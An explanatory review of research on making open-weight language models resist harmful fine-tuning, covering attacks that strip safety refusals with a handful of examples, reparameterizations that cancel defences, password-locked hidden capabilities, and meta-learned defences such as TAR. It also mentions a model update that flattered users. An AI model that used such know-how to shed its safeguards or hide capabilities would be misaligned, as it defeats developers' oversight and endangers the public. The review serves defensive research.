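# In-principle limits on making language models resistant to harmful fine-tuning

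## What it means for a model to resist harmful fine-tuning

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that makes an AI model perform a task its developer wanted to bar (the restricted task). It matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter them. These developers want their models to have fine-tuning resistance, which means that reaching a given level of performance on the restricted task should take many training steps, a lot of data or a lot of compute.

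### Weights, loss and who runs the optimiser

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Billions of adjustable numbers, the weights or parameters, determine those probabilities. Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a language model this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text it ought to have produced, so a confident right prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. The training program computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient) and then moves every weight a little way downhill:

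$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is all the weights after $t$ updates, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. This update rule is called gradient descent. Practical optimisers (the programs that carry out the updates) refine the rule and usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples.

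Fine-tuning trains an already trained model on new data, usually far less of it, using the same procedure as earlier training. Developers use it to build safeguards. After a model has learned from a vast body of text, they fine-tune it on example answers and human ratings until it refuses requests such as those for help with fraud. The update rule doesn't depend on who supplied the data or why, so the same procedure can also remove these refusals.

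Who runs the optimiser therefore matters a great deal. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service: the customer uploads examples, the company trains on its own machines, and the customer gets to use the result without ever holding the weights. The company can check both ends of the process. Microsoft screens the training data on its Azure service, fails the job if harmful content exceeds a set severity, and evaluates the finished model before the customer can deploy it. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, the company tests each finished model in 13 categories of harm and blocks deployment if too many answers in a category fail. (OpenAI is winding this service down and no longer admits new users.)

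With open weights, none of these checks applies. The attacker chooses the data, the optimiser, the learning rate and the stopping point, and can start again from the original file after every failure. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, add that users can easily switch off any filter shipped with the model, and that a release is irreversible. When an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with millions of monthly downloads. The developer of an open-weight model must therefore build any protection against fine-tuning into the weights before release.

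### The 2023 finding and the record since

Most of this literature starts from an October 2023 result. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models that had gone through extensive safety training: GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could access only through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published. They trained the models on small sets of harmful requests with compliant answers. They then gave each model 330 other harmful requests, covering 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade every response from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of responses that received the worst grade.

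| Model | Before | After 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service, and the same attack on Llama-2 took five gradient steps. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had lost a general tendency to refuse rather than just memorised ten bad answers. Qi and colleagues infer that safety training makes only fairly superficial changes to a model. OpenAI's control over the process did not help much, since its data moderation at the time flagged none of the 100 examples. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) concluded in a policy brief on the study that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

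Both models could presumably already produce the harmful answers before fine-tuning, so the finding only covers fine-tuning that brings out an existing ability. Teaching a model something it cannot do at all may take far more training. Resistance can refer to either case, and evidence about one does not apply to the other.

Refusals in open-weight models are still easy to remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 such models against nine kinds of tampering, eight of them forms of fine-tuning, and searched over 40 configurations for each pairing of model and attack. It scored the answers with StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 that rises as a response to a harmful request becomes more compliant, specific and convincing. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that most raised its score, including five models to which researchers had added published defences.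 Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters produced scores between 0.86 and 0.93, so being larger did not protect them.

Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The condition matters because a model that complies with harmful requests may still be of little use to an attacker if the attack has damaged its abilities. When they dropped the condition and maximised harmfulness alone, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

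Defences also tend to do worse in outside tests than their inventors report. According to Casper and colleagues, papers on defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while the best result in tests by outside teams is around several hundred steps. One step usually uses several examples, so the gap may be smaller than it looks, but it would still be large enough to make self-reported resistance weak evidence.

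Safeguards can weaken without anyone attacking them. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a harmless set of instructions and answers, the share of responses rated most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Llama-2, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. They suggest that the new training may overwrite the earlier safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness. Mixing some safety examples into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to about 20%.

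An honest developer has good reason to add such examples, test the result and repair it, but someone who wants the safeguards gone will leave them out. A defence can therefore reduce accidental loss of safeguards but do nothing against deliberate removal. Hossain and colleagues observed this with a defence called CRL. Against harmless fine-tuning, it lowered the average StrongREJECT score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.35 to 0.26, but against malicious attacks the average was 0.85 with or without it. The arguments about limits address deliberate removal, which is the harder problem.

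### Recovery time and the attack family

"Resists several hundred steps" is an incomplete claim until someone specifies the steps of which attack, and the point at which the attack has succeeded. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a definition that supplies both. Let $\mathcal{L}_D(\theta)$ be the average loss on a set $D$ of examples of the restricted task. An attack $\mathcal{A}$ is a full training recipe: which weights to change, with which optimiser and learning rate, and how to draw the examples. The defender fixes a threshold $\epsilon$, below which the model counts as having recovered the task. The recovery time is the first step at which the expected loss is at or below that threshold:

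$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; \mathcal{A}) = \inf\{t : \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}[\mathcal{L}_D(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\}$$

The expectation averages over random elements of the attack, such as the order of the examples. If the loss never falls to $\epsilon$, the recovery time is infinite.

A real attacker picks the recipe. A claim of resistance must therefore name an attack family $\mathfrak{A}$, the set of training methods against which it is supposed to hold, and the figure that counts is the one for the fastest member:

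$$\tau^{\epsilon}_{\mathfrak{A}}(\theta) = \inf_{\mathcal{A} \in \mathfrak{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; \mathcal{A})$$

The infimum is the greatest lower bound, which for whole numbers of steps is the smallest value in the set. Enlarging the family can lower this value but never raise it.

An invented model with two weights shows how much the members of a family can differ. Its output is $a \times b$, the restricted task is to output 1, and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$. The developer releases it with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so the output is 0 and the loss is 0.5. Suppose the task counts as recovered when the loss falls to 0.005, which happens when the output reaches 0.9. An attacker who trains only $a$ with a learning rate of 0.01 closes 1% of the remaining distance to 1 at each step and needs 230 steps. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step closes half the distance and the attack takes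 4 steps. The curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply it bends as the weights change, limits how high the attacker can set the learning rate. Here the limit is 2, above which each step overshoots and lands farther from the target, so the loss grows.

The attacker can also alter the weights before training starts. Multiplying $b$ by 10 and dividing $a$ by 10 leaves their product unchanged, so the model's output is still 0. A change of the weights that leaves every output the same is called a reparameterization. After this one, a change in $a$ has ten times the effect on the output, and the gradient is also ten times as large. The attack now succeeds in a single step, even at the slow learning rate of 0.01. The developer can rescale the weights in the opposite direction. If the model is released with $b = 0.1$, its output is the same, but the slow attack takes about 23,000 steps. A developer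 who tested only that attack could report a hundredfold gain in resistance, which an attacker could cancel by multiplying $b$ by 10.

Something similar happens in trained networks. Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to unlearn a task. In one run, the resulting model needed 280 training steps to recover the task. After a reparameterization that left its outputs unchanged, it needed only 25, with the same attack data and the same range of learning rates. The exact ratio means little because this is a single run on such a small model, but the result shows that a model's behaviour at release doesn't determine its recovery time.

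Changing the attack's strength can matter as much. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weak attack, a short one whose data were almost all harmless, and cut the StrongREJECT score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, every defended model in the same comparison still reached 0.82 or more, so each result describes the defence only against its own family of attacks.

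The definition counts only the updates made after any preparation of the weights, so the effort of a laborious preparation has to be measured separately. It also ignores whether the model is still useful for other tasks afterward, unless the definition of success includes that. Rosati and colleagues note that the definition can include it by counting only attacks that keep the loss of general ability within a fixed tolerance. *TamperBench* did much the same with its limit of a tenth.

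### Four conditions for a defence

Slow recovery alone is easy to achieve, since a model with random weights resists fine-tuning very well. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) sets out what else a defence must deliver. It calls a model immunized if it meets conditions of resistance, stability, generalisation and, optionally, trainability.

The defender chooses a measure $f$ of how harmful the model's outputs are and a threshold $\phi$ for the most harm that is acceptable. Strong resistance means that $f(M^*_t) \le \phi$ at every $t$, where $M^*_t$ is the defended model after $t$ steps of harmful training, so no attack succeeds however long it runs. Weak resistance means that the inequality holds for every step within the attacker's budget of $T$ steps. In terms of recovery time, with harmfulness in place of loss, $\tau$ is infinite under strong resistance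 and larger than $T$ under weak resistance. The formulas in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* cover the steps of a training run but don't specify which attacks are allowed. The paper limits these to supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers, and urges researchers to try a wide range of learning rates and to design adaptive attacks, which are made by someone who knows the defence.

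The choice of the threshold $\phi$ can decide whether a model counts as resistant. A strict threshold requires the model after the attack to be no more harmful than the safeguarded model was before it. A laxer one requires only that the model be less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack. The 2024 paper accepts the laxer threshold as an early research target but does not call meeting it a defence.

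Stability requires that the defended model perform about as well on harmless tasks as the original. Defences that seem to succeed tend to fail this requirement. TAR, a meta-learned defence that trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, lowered the worst-case StrongREJECT score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12 in tests by Hossain and colleagues. But before any attack, the defended model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format account for 0.08 of that 0.27 drop, and wrong answers account for the rest.

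A defence must generalise because the defender will not have the attacker's data. In-domain generalisation means that a defence built on one sample of toxic text, for instance, also holds against training on a different sample of toxic text. Cross-domain generalisation is a stronger requirement, under which a defence built on toxic text should also hold against training on answers to dangerous questions. It is an open question how much generalisation of either kind is realistic to expect.

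Trainability means that harmless fine-tuning still works and takes about as many steps as on the undefended model. The condition is optional because a model without it could still be safe. The argument for including it is that people fine-tune open models for ordinary commercial and scientific purposes, and if a defence gets in their way, they will have an innocent reason to remove it and share the resulting model. Trainability is also in tension with resistance, since both concern the same optimiser acting on the same weights.

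The framework assumes an attacker who has enough harmful data but cannot afford to train a language model from scratch. For attackers who can, the proposed safeguard is controls on computing power.

### Three readings of the goal

"Resistant to harmful fine-tuning" can mean that harmful fine-tuning is impossible with any amount of data and compute, that it requires more than a specified amount, or that it requires as much as training a model from scratch. The same evidence can refute one of these claims without refuting another.

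A model has strong resistance, or an infinite recovery time, if no attack in the family can succeed, whatever resources the attacker uses. No model can have it if the family includes every way of changing the weights, because whoever holds the file can overwrite it with another model's weights, or reset it to random numbers and train from scratch. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, and Qi and colleagues point out that large neural networks can fit almost any data, even randomly labelled data. A defensible claim of impossibility must therefore restrict either the training methods or what the attacker can do with the file. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* mentions cryptographic schemes that restrict the attacker's use of the file by preventing anyone from modifying the weights without authorisation.

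Most defences aim to resist attacks up to some budget, and Casper and colleagues think the only practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning onerous enough. The difficulty is that a budget that looks large in training steps may be small in money. They estimate that an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. If a thousand steps cost $10, a defence that increased the number of steps an attack needs from 100 to 10,000 would be a remarkable technical result, but it would raise the attacker's bill only from $1 to $100. Harmful data may be harder to obtain than computing time, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether that is a real bottleneck. A claim of resistance in this sense means little unless the attacker and the price are specified.

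No defence can make harmful fine-tuning harder than training from scratch, because an attacker can ignore released weights that don't help. If a defence reached that limit, publishing the weights would give the attacker no help with the restricted task. The limit depends on whether "scratch" means random weights or a pretrained model that was never taught the task. In the BERT-Tiny experiment of Rosati and colleagues, models scrubbed of the task took 252 steps on average to recover it. The untaught pretrained model learned it in about 75 steps, while a network with random weights had not learned it after 1,000. The scrubbed models therefore resisted learning the task more than the untaught model but much less than the random network, though the comparison is rough because the untaught model was also weaker on the tasks that scrubbing was meant to spare.

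The gap between those two baselines is presumably enormous for a large language model, because most of the expense of training goes into general language and reasoning ability. A developer who publishes a useful model also publishes that ability, and the attacker's training starts from it.

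## The case that a retained capability is cheap to redirect

If an attacker's training starts from abilities that the developer has already paid for, it may have very little left to do. The pessimistic position on fine-tuning resistance turns this thought into an argument with three premises:

- P1: If a model uses a capability in permitted work, its released weights must compute that capability.
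- P2: Choosing a harmful use of the capability takes little extra information.
- P3: Ordinary training finds the necessary change quickly.

Misusing a capability therefore takes little effort compared with building it. A model that helps programmers find security flaws in their own code has to recognise flaws, and an attacker wants the same skill to use on other people's code. The model needed an enormous amount of training to learn to recognise flaws, but the difference between the two uses can be stated in one sentence.

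The conclusion is about the cost of redirecting a capability relative to the cost of building it. If a capability cost $100 million to build and $1 million to redirect, the conclusion would be true, but most attackers still couldn't afford to redirect it. The claim that redirection is cheap in dollars is a separate, empirical one, and it rests on results like the 20-cent attack by Qi and colleagues.

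### A model with one switch

An invented model shows the argument at its strongest. Its response to a restricted question is a mixture of an intact answer and a refusal:

$$\text{output} = (1-g)\cdot\text{answer} + g\cdot\text{refusal}$$

The model refuses with probability $g$ and gives the answer with probability $1-g$. The part that produces the answer may contain billions of weights, but the gate $g = 1/(1+e^{-w})$ depends on a single weight $w$. The developer releases the model with $w = 5$, which makes $g$ about 0.993, so the model answers roughly 7 requests in 1,000.

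An attacker then trains $w$ on examples of the answer. The loss is $-\log(1-g)$, plus a term for the answer itself that does not depend on $w$. Its gradient with respect to $w$ is $g$, so the gradient is largest when the model is most likely to refuse. With a learning rate of 1, six steps bring $w$ to −0.19 and $g$ to 0.45, and the model answers more often than it refuses. Releasing the model with $w = 50$ would add 45 steps, but the attacker could offset them by raising the learning rate tenfold. The number of steps does not depend on how hard the answer was to learn.

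The attack is much weaker if the attacker has no example answers and can only reward the model when it happens to give one. The average reward is $1-g$, and its gradient has size $g(1-g)$, which is about 0.0066 at the start. This is 150 times smaller than with example answers, because the model almost never gives an answer that can be rewarded. So even in this mathematical model, P3 depends on what the attacker can train with.

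Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate the risk from real models in a way that closely resembles the gate. They multiply a model's accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects by the rate at which it complies with dangerous requests. In the invented model, this would be the quality of the answer times $1-g$. They compared Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with and without their safeguards, at sizes from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, and found that the gap between the two versions widened as models grew. The gate picture predicts this, since a larger model would give a better answer if it did not refuse. The product is only a rough estimate, because it assumes that a model is as accurate when it helps with an open-ended dangerous request as it is on a multiple-choice test.

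A real model has no single weight that controls refusal. Fine-tuning usually changes many weights at once, including those that produce the answer. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can degrade abilities learned in pretraining, including reasoning. The damage to Qwen3-8B in tests by Hossain and colleagues is an extreme case. But if refusal is anything like a gate, there may be ways past it that involve no training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that attack success on safeguarded models rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96% without any fine-tuning.

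### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

P1 is nearly true by definition, since a model can't do permitted work with a capability it lacks. The empirical question is whether training a model not to do something removes the ability or only suppresses it.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied fine-tuning by looking inside small networks. They first trained a network mostly to count how often the letter "a" occurred in a string, then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some versions of the fine-tuning data, "b" always occurred exactly once more than "a", so the network could get every example right by counting "a" as before and adding one.

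The network seems to have done much the same when trained with a low learning rate. Deleting only 5 to 15 neurons (the network's computing units) brought back the old skill and spoiled the new one. A linear readout could also recover the count of "a" from the network's intermediate layers, although the network no longer gave that count as its final output. Jain and colleagues call the added part a wrapper, meaning a small, local change on top of a capability that is otherwise unchanged.

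They then trained the networks to count "a" again. Networks whose pretraining had included a fair amount of practice with both letters relearned the skill within 100 to 1,000 updates. Those that had had almost no practice with "b" in pretraining took about 3,000. A comparison network that had only ever learned to count "b" needed 4,500 updates, and a higher learning rate, to count "a" perfectly. Compared with that network, the group that had practiced both letters needed far fewer updates, but the other group needed only about a third fewer.

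A test on language was closer to the case of a safeguard. Jain and colleagues trained small language models to write children's stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned the models in several ways to avoid twists. They then trained them to write twists again, alongside a control model whose pretraining data had contained no twists. In one comparison, both models started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 updates, the model that had previously written twists included them in 56% of its stories, and the control in 31%. After 300 updates, the rates were 69% and 44%, but by 3,000 the control had caught up, at 81% against 75%. The individual figures are noisy (another model went from 88% down to 50% between two measurements), but every model that had previously written twists relearned them in fewer updates than the control.

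These results support the wrapper picture for light fine-tuning of small models. But Jain and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed the underlying computation when they used a higher learning rate and data in which the shortcut of counting "a" didn't work. The experiments are from 2023 and used models that are tiny by current standards, so they explain how a capability could survive safety training but don't establish how much of it survives in a large model.

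### How little information redirection takes

The older evidence for P2 is a count of the adjustable numbers that fine-tuning needs. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa by adjusting only 200 numbers, which a fixed random rule spread across all the model's weights. This achieved 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Larger models tended to need fewer numbers. But MRPC is a yes-or-no task, and the count doesn't measure information, because each number can carry many bits.

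Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure the information directly. The hypothesis in their title is that models learn nearly all of their knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly brings it to the surface. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance level $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level with the model's help:

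$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program $P$ may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or extra weights, and its length is measured in bits. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs of all three kinds and recorded the shortest one that reached each score. Their figures are upper bounds, so the true minimum may be smaller.

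On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of only 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, or the length of a short paragraph) raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer ones hardly improved on that. No program helped models that hadn't been pretrained. Olmo3-7B's best score was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining, so nearly all of the ability came from the pretrained weights.

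Gaining the last few points could take a far larger program. SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of 6.2 gigabytes, about the space needed to store all of its weights at 16 bits each. P2 therefore holds for good performance on this task but not always for the best performance that fine-tuning can reach. The difference matters for any restricted task on which a mediocre answer is useless.

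The results change again after post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. Post-trained models gained almost nothing from programs longer than about 10,000 bits, so they were already close to their best with very little help. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that post-training had included training data for these same tests, which explains part of the effect. An attacker usually starts from a post-trained model too, but its developer has trained it away from the restricted task.

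All the tasks in the study were harmless, so applying its numbers to harmful use assumes that the restricted task resembles school maths or translation in how much of it the model has already learned. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that the same framework could measure what an open-weight release gives an attacker, by subtracting the complexity of a harmful task with the model from its complexity without the model. If the difference is small, the release doesn't make the task much easier. No one has a good way to estimate the complexity without the model.

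Even a perfect measurement of this kind would not settle P3, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. A short program can still be hard to find, just as a random 128-bit password is only 16 bytes long but no one can find it by guessing.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested how easily training finds a capability they knew was present. They trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. They then fine-tuned these locked models without the password and measured how much of the hidden capability came back. Most of the locked models had seven billion parameters, and the main tasks were writing code, solving competition maths problems, explaining errors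 in code and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Four good demonstrations worked nearly as well as 512 on every task except MMLU, which needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written solution gives the model more information than a single-letter MMLU answer and is harder to memorise. For code and maths, the fine-tuned models performed almost as well as with the password. Demonstrations from one domain also tended to unlock skills in others, even when each domain had its own password. If refusals work in a similar way, an attacker may not need examples of the exact task.

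Recovery was less reliable when the demonstrations were poor or missing. Training on answers from a weaker model, Llama-7B, restored only part of the hidden skill. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct attempts. This recovered most of the skill at writing code and explaining errors, but it did worse on maths, where the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never solved a problem. When the locked model imitated random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing. The 150-fold difference between the two gradients in the gate example has the same cause.

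P3 is therefore best supported for skills where an attacker can already show the model what a good answer looks like. It is less well supported for skills the attacker can't demonstrate, which are presumably those where a very capable model would help an attacker most.

Unlocking may also be harder in other settings than it was in this study. Before locking most of the skills, Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model to be especially good at the task, which may have made the skill unusually easy to recover. They added the lock by fine-tuning, which is the easiest kind of change to undo according to the wrapper account. To check this, they trained a very small model from scratch with the lock in place, and unlocking it took two to four times as much data. That is still not much data, but it shows that the way a developer hides a skill affects how much data is needed to recover it. They also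 did not try to build a lock that would resist fine-tuning.

### Drift back toward pretraining

A password lock is an artificial safeguard, but Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary training toward desired behaviour in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining, which they call elasticity. If they are right, this tendency helps an attacker who fine-tunes away a safeguard.

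Their theoretical argument treats a language model as a compression program, since a model that assigns high probability to a text can also encode it in few bits. Suppose that the pretraining data is $k$ times as large as the alignment data (the data that teaches the desired behaviour), and that a small new dataset then disturbs the model. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses the pretraining data and the alignment data, and let $l$ be the size of the new dataset relative to the alignment data. Ji and colleagues derive

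$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means equal up to a constant factor. If there is 100,000 times more pretraining data than alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data should deteriorate on the order of 100,000 times faster.

The theorem makes strong simplifying assumptions. It treats the model as if it had trained on all three datasets together, but in practice fine-tuning comes last and usually leaves out the earlier data. It also assumes that the data follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution, an assumption that Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation. The formula may capture a real tendency, but these assumptions make it unsuitable for predicting how many steps an attack will take.

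To test whether models resist alignment, Ji and colleagues saved three successive stages of a fine-tuning run and trained each stage on text generated by the others. In all 27 comparisons, training loss was lower when a model moved back to an earlier stage than when it moved forward. However, the differences ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096, and a lower loss might only mean that the earlier stage's text was more predictable.

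The evidence for a rebound is more striking. Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on the most safe examples were the safest at first, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe than the others. Safety also dropped faster at first in larger models (among three sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining. This suggests that more safety training of the usual kind may not make a model more resistant. But the second round of training taught the models to be unsafe, so the experiment can't easily separate a pull toward pretraining from the ordinary effect of the new data.

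A more recent study separates the two somewhat better. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models to be safe and then fine-tuned some of them on harmless instructions that had nothing to do with safety. As in the Alpaca trials by Qi and colleagues, the models became less safe, and they did so faster if their safety training had been narrow, for example if it had used the same refusal template every time. In a simplified version of their theory, the pull away from the current behaviour is

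$$-\pi^{+}\sum_i (\tilde{\pi}^{+}_i)^2 + \pi^{-}\sum_i (\tilde{\pi}^{-}_i)^2$$

Here $\pi^{+}$ and $\pi^{-}$ are the probabilities of a safe and an unsafe answer, and $\tilde{\pi}^{+}_i$ and $\tilde{\pi}^{-}_i$ are the probabilities of each possible next word within those two kinds of answer. A negative total pulls the model toward unsafe answers. If every safe answer begins with the same word, the first sum at that position is 1. If ten first words are equally likely, the sum is 0.1, and the pull on a safe model is about a tenth as strong. Huang and colleagues tested whether models behaved as the theory predicts but did not measure these forces directly.

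The formula also applies in the other direction, and the models behaved as it predicts. When Huang and colleagues trained models to misbehave and then retrained them on harmless answers, most of the misbehaviour disappeared within a few steps. But among models that had returned to the same score, those that had first received more training to misbehave relearned the misbehaviour faster. A pull toward pretraining alone would not explain this difference. A model repaired after harmful fine-tuning may therefore be easier to corrupt a second time, even if it looks as safe as before.

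This work gives P3 some support because recent fine-tuning of either kind seems easy to reverse, not because models have a built-in preference for harm. How easy it is to reverse depends partly on the data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that some training examples cause much more drift than others, especially those that differ most from what the safeguarded model would have written.

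### Where the argument can fail

P1 covers only what permitted work needs. A model can help with chemistry homework without having read how to make a particular toxin. If a developer keeps such material out of the training data, or manages to erase it later, the model has no finished answer for the refusal to block, so opening the gate in the invented model would achieve nothing. The attacker would first have to teach the model the missing knowledge.

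Teaching a model a skill that was left out of pretraining may not take much more training than redirecting one it already has. The control model in the story experiment had never seen a twist in pretraining, but it caught up within 3,000 updates, presumably because a twist is a small addition for a model that can already write stories. The benefit of leaving out a skill depends on how different it is from everything the model still learns.

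P3 can fail even if the capability is fully present. Suppose the answer appears only when 40 switches are all in the right position, and every wrong combination produces the same refusal. The right combination fits in five bytes, so P2 holds. But the loss is the same for every wrong combination, so it gives training no direction to follow, and the attacker has to search about 1.1 trillion combinations.

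Someone who holds the weights could try to bypass the switches instead, so a lock like this would need cryptography to hide the answer itself. Meta-learned defences aim only to make the path from refusal to answer so long or so steep that training needs many more steps. Both approaches are harder because the model must still be able to use the same capability freely for acceptable requests.

The experiments on P3 described here show that ordinary training quickly undoes other ordinary training, but none of them tested a model designed to be hard to retrain. Even so, when a lock was built in from the start, retraining needed two to four times as much data, and training removed varied refusals more slowly than uniform ones. These gains are small, but they would be impossible if the speed at which an attacker could recover a capability depended only on whether the model still had it.

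## The case that harmful fine-tuning can be made expensive

Researchers who build defences against harmful fine-tuning mostly accept that someone who holds a model's weights can eventually retrain it. They dispute P3, the pessimistic argument's premise that ordinary training finds the necessary change quickly. The speed depends on the starting weights, which the developer chooses.

In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) describe the aim as raising the compute, data and talent that an attacker needs, and see this as one layer of protection among several. A licence does not stop someone who ignores it, and restricted access stops working once the weights leak, as those of Meta's Llama did in 2023. If the weights are hard to misuse, some protection remains after a leak. Attackers also differ in money and skill, so a defence that a well-funded group can overcome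 may still stop many others.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) are similarly modest about TAR, the defence for language models they present in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They expect attackers to get around it eventually and recommend it as a supplement to other measures. They add that developers have a legal reason to use such defences, since tort law requires reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm.

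Henderson and colleagues also put the aim in mathematical form. Suppose an attacker has $n$ examples of the restricted task, $D_n$, and tries every training method $f$ in a set $\mathcal{F}$. The advantage that the released weights $\theta$ give this attacker is

$$\mathcal{E}^{n}(\theta) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M(f(\theta, D_n)) - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M(f(\theta^{r}, D_n))$$

where $M$ measures performance on the restricted task and $\theta^{r}$ is a network of the same design with random weights. If the advantage is zero or less, the attacker might as well start from scratch. When data are plentiful, Henderson and colleagues would instead fix a level of performance and count how much compute the released weights save in reaching it, which amounts to comparing recovery times.

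### Simulating the attack during training

The main method for reaching this goal comes from meta-learning, which trains a model so that its later training will go a certain way. Usually the purpose is to find starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. The defender looks for the opposite on the restricted task, while keeping the permitted tasks intact:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{permitted}}(\theta) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{restricted}}(\mathcal{A}(\theta))\right]$$

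Here $\mathcal{A}(\theta)$ is the set of weights that a simulated attack produces when it starts from $\theta$. The expectation averages over the attacks that the defender simulates, and $\lambda$ sets how much resistance counts relative to permitted performance. Because of the minus sign, training pushes up the restricted loss measured after the attack.

Training repeats four steps:

1. The defender copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on the restricted task for a fixed number of steps. This is the inner loop.
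2. The defender measures the copy's loss on other examples of the restricted task.
3. The outer loop changes the original weights in the direction that would have made this loss higher.
4. The same update lowers the loss on permitted data. The defender then discards the copy and begins again with a new simulated attack.

The earlier two-weight model, with an output of $a \times b$ and a target of 1, shows why the simulation matters. When the model was released with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the slow attack on $a$ took 230 steps to succeed. If the developer tries to prolong the attack by raising the restricted loss directly, in small steps, until it is four times as high, $a$ moves to about −0.79 and $b$ to about 1.27. The model looks safer because its output is farther from the target, but the larger $b$ makes each step of the attack more effective, and the attack succeeds after 184 steps.

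If the developer instead measures the loss after 64 simulated attack steps, the gradient update lowers $b$. Lowering $b$ to 0.5 while $a$ stays at 0 doesn't change the output at release, but it lengthens the attack to 920 steps. An attacker can still cancel this delay by raising the learning rate, so defenders simulate a variety of attacks.

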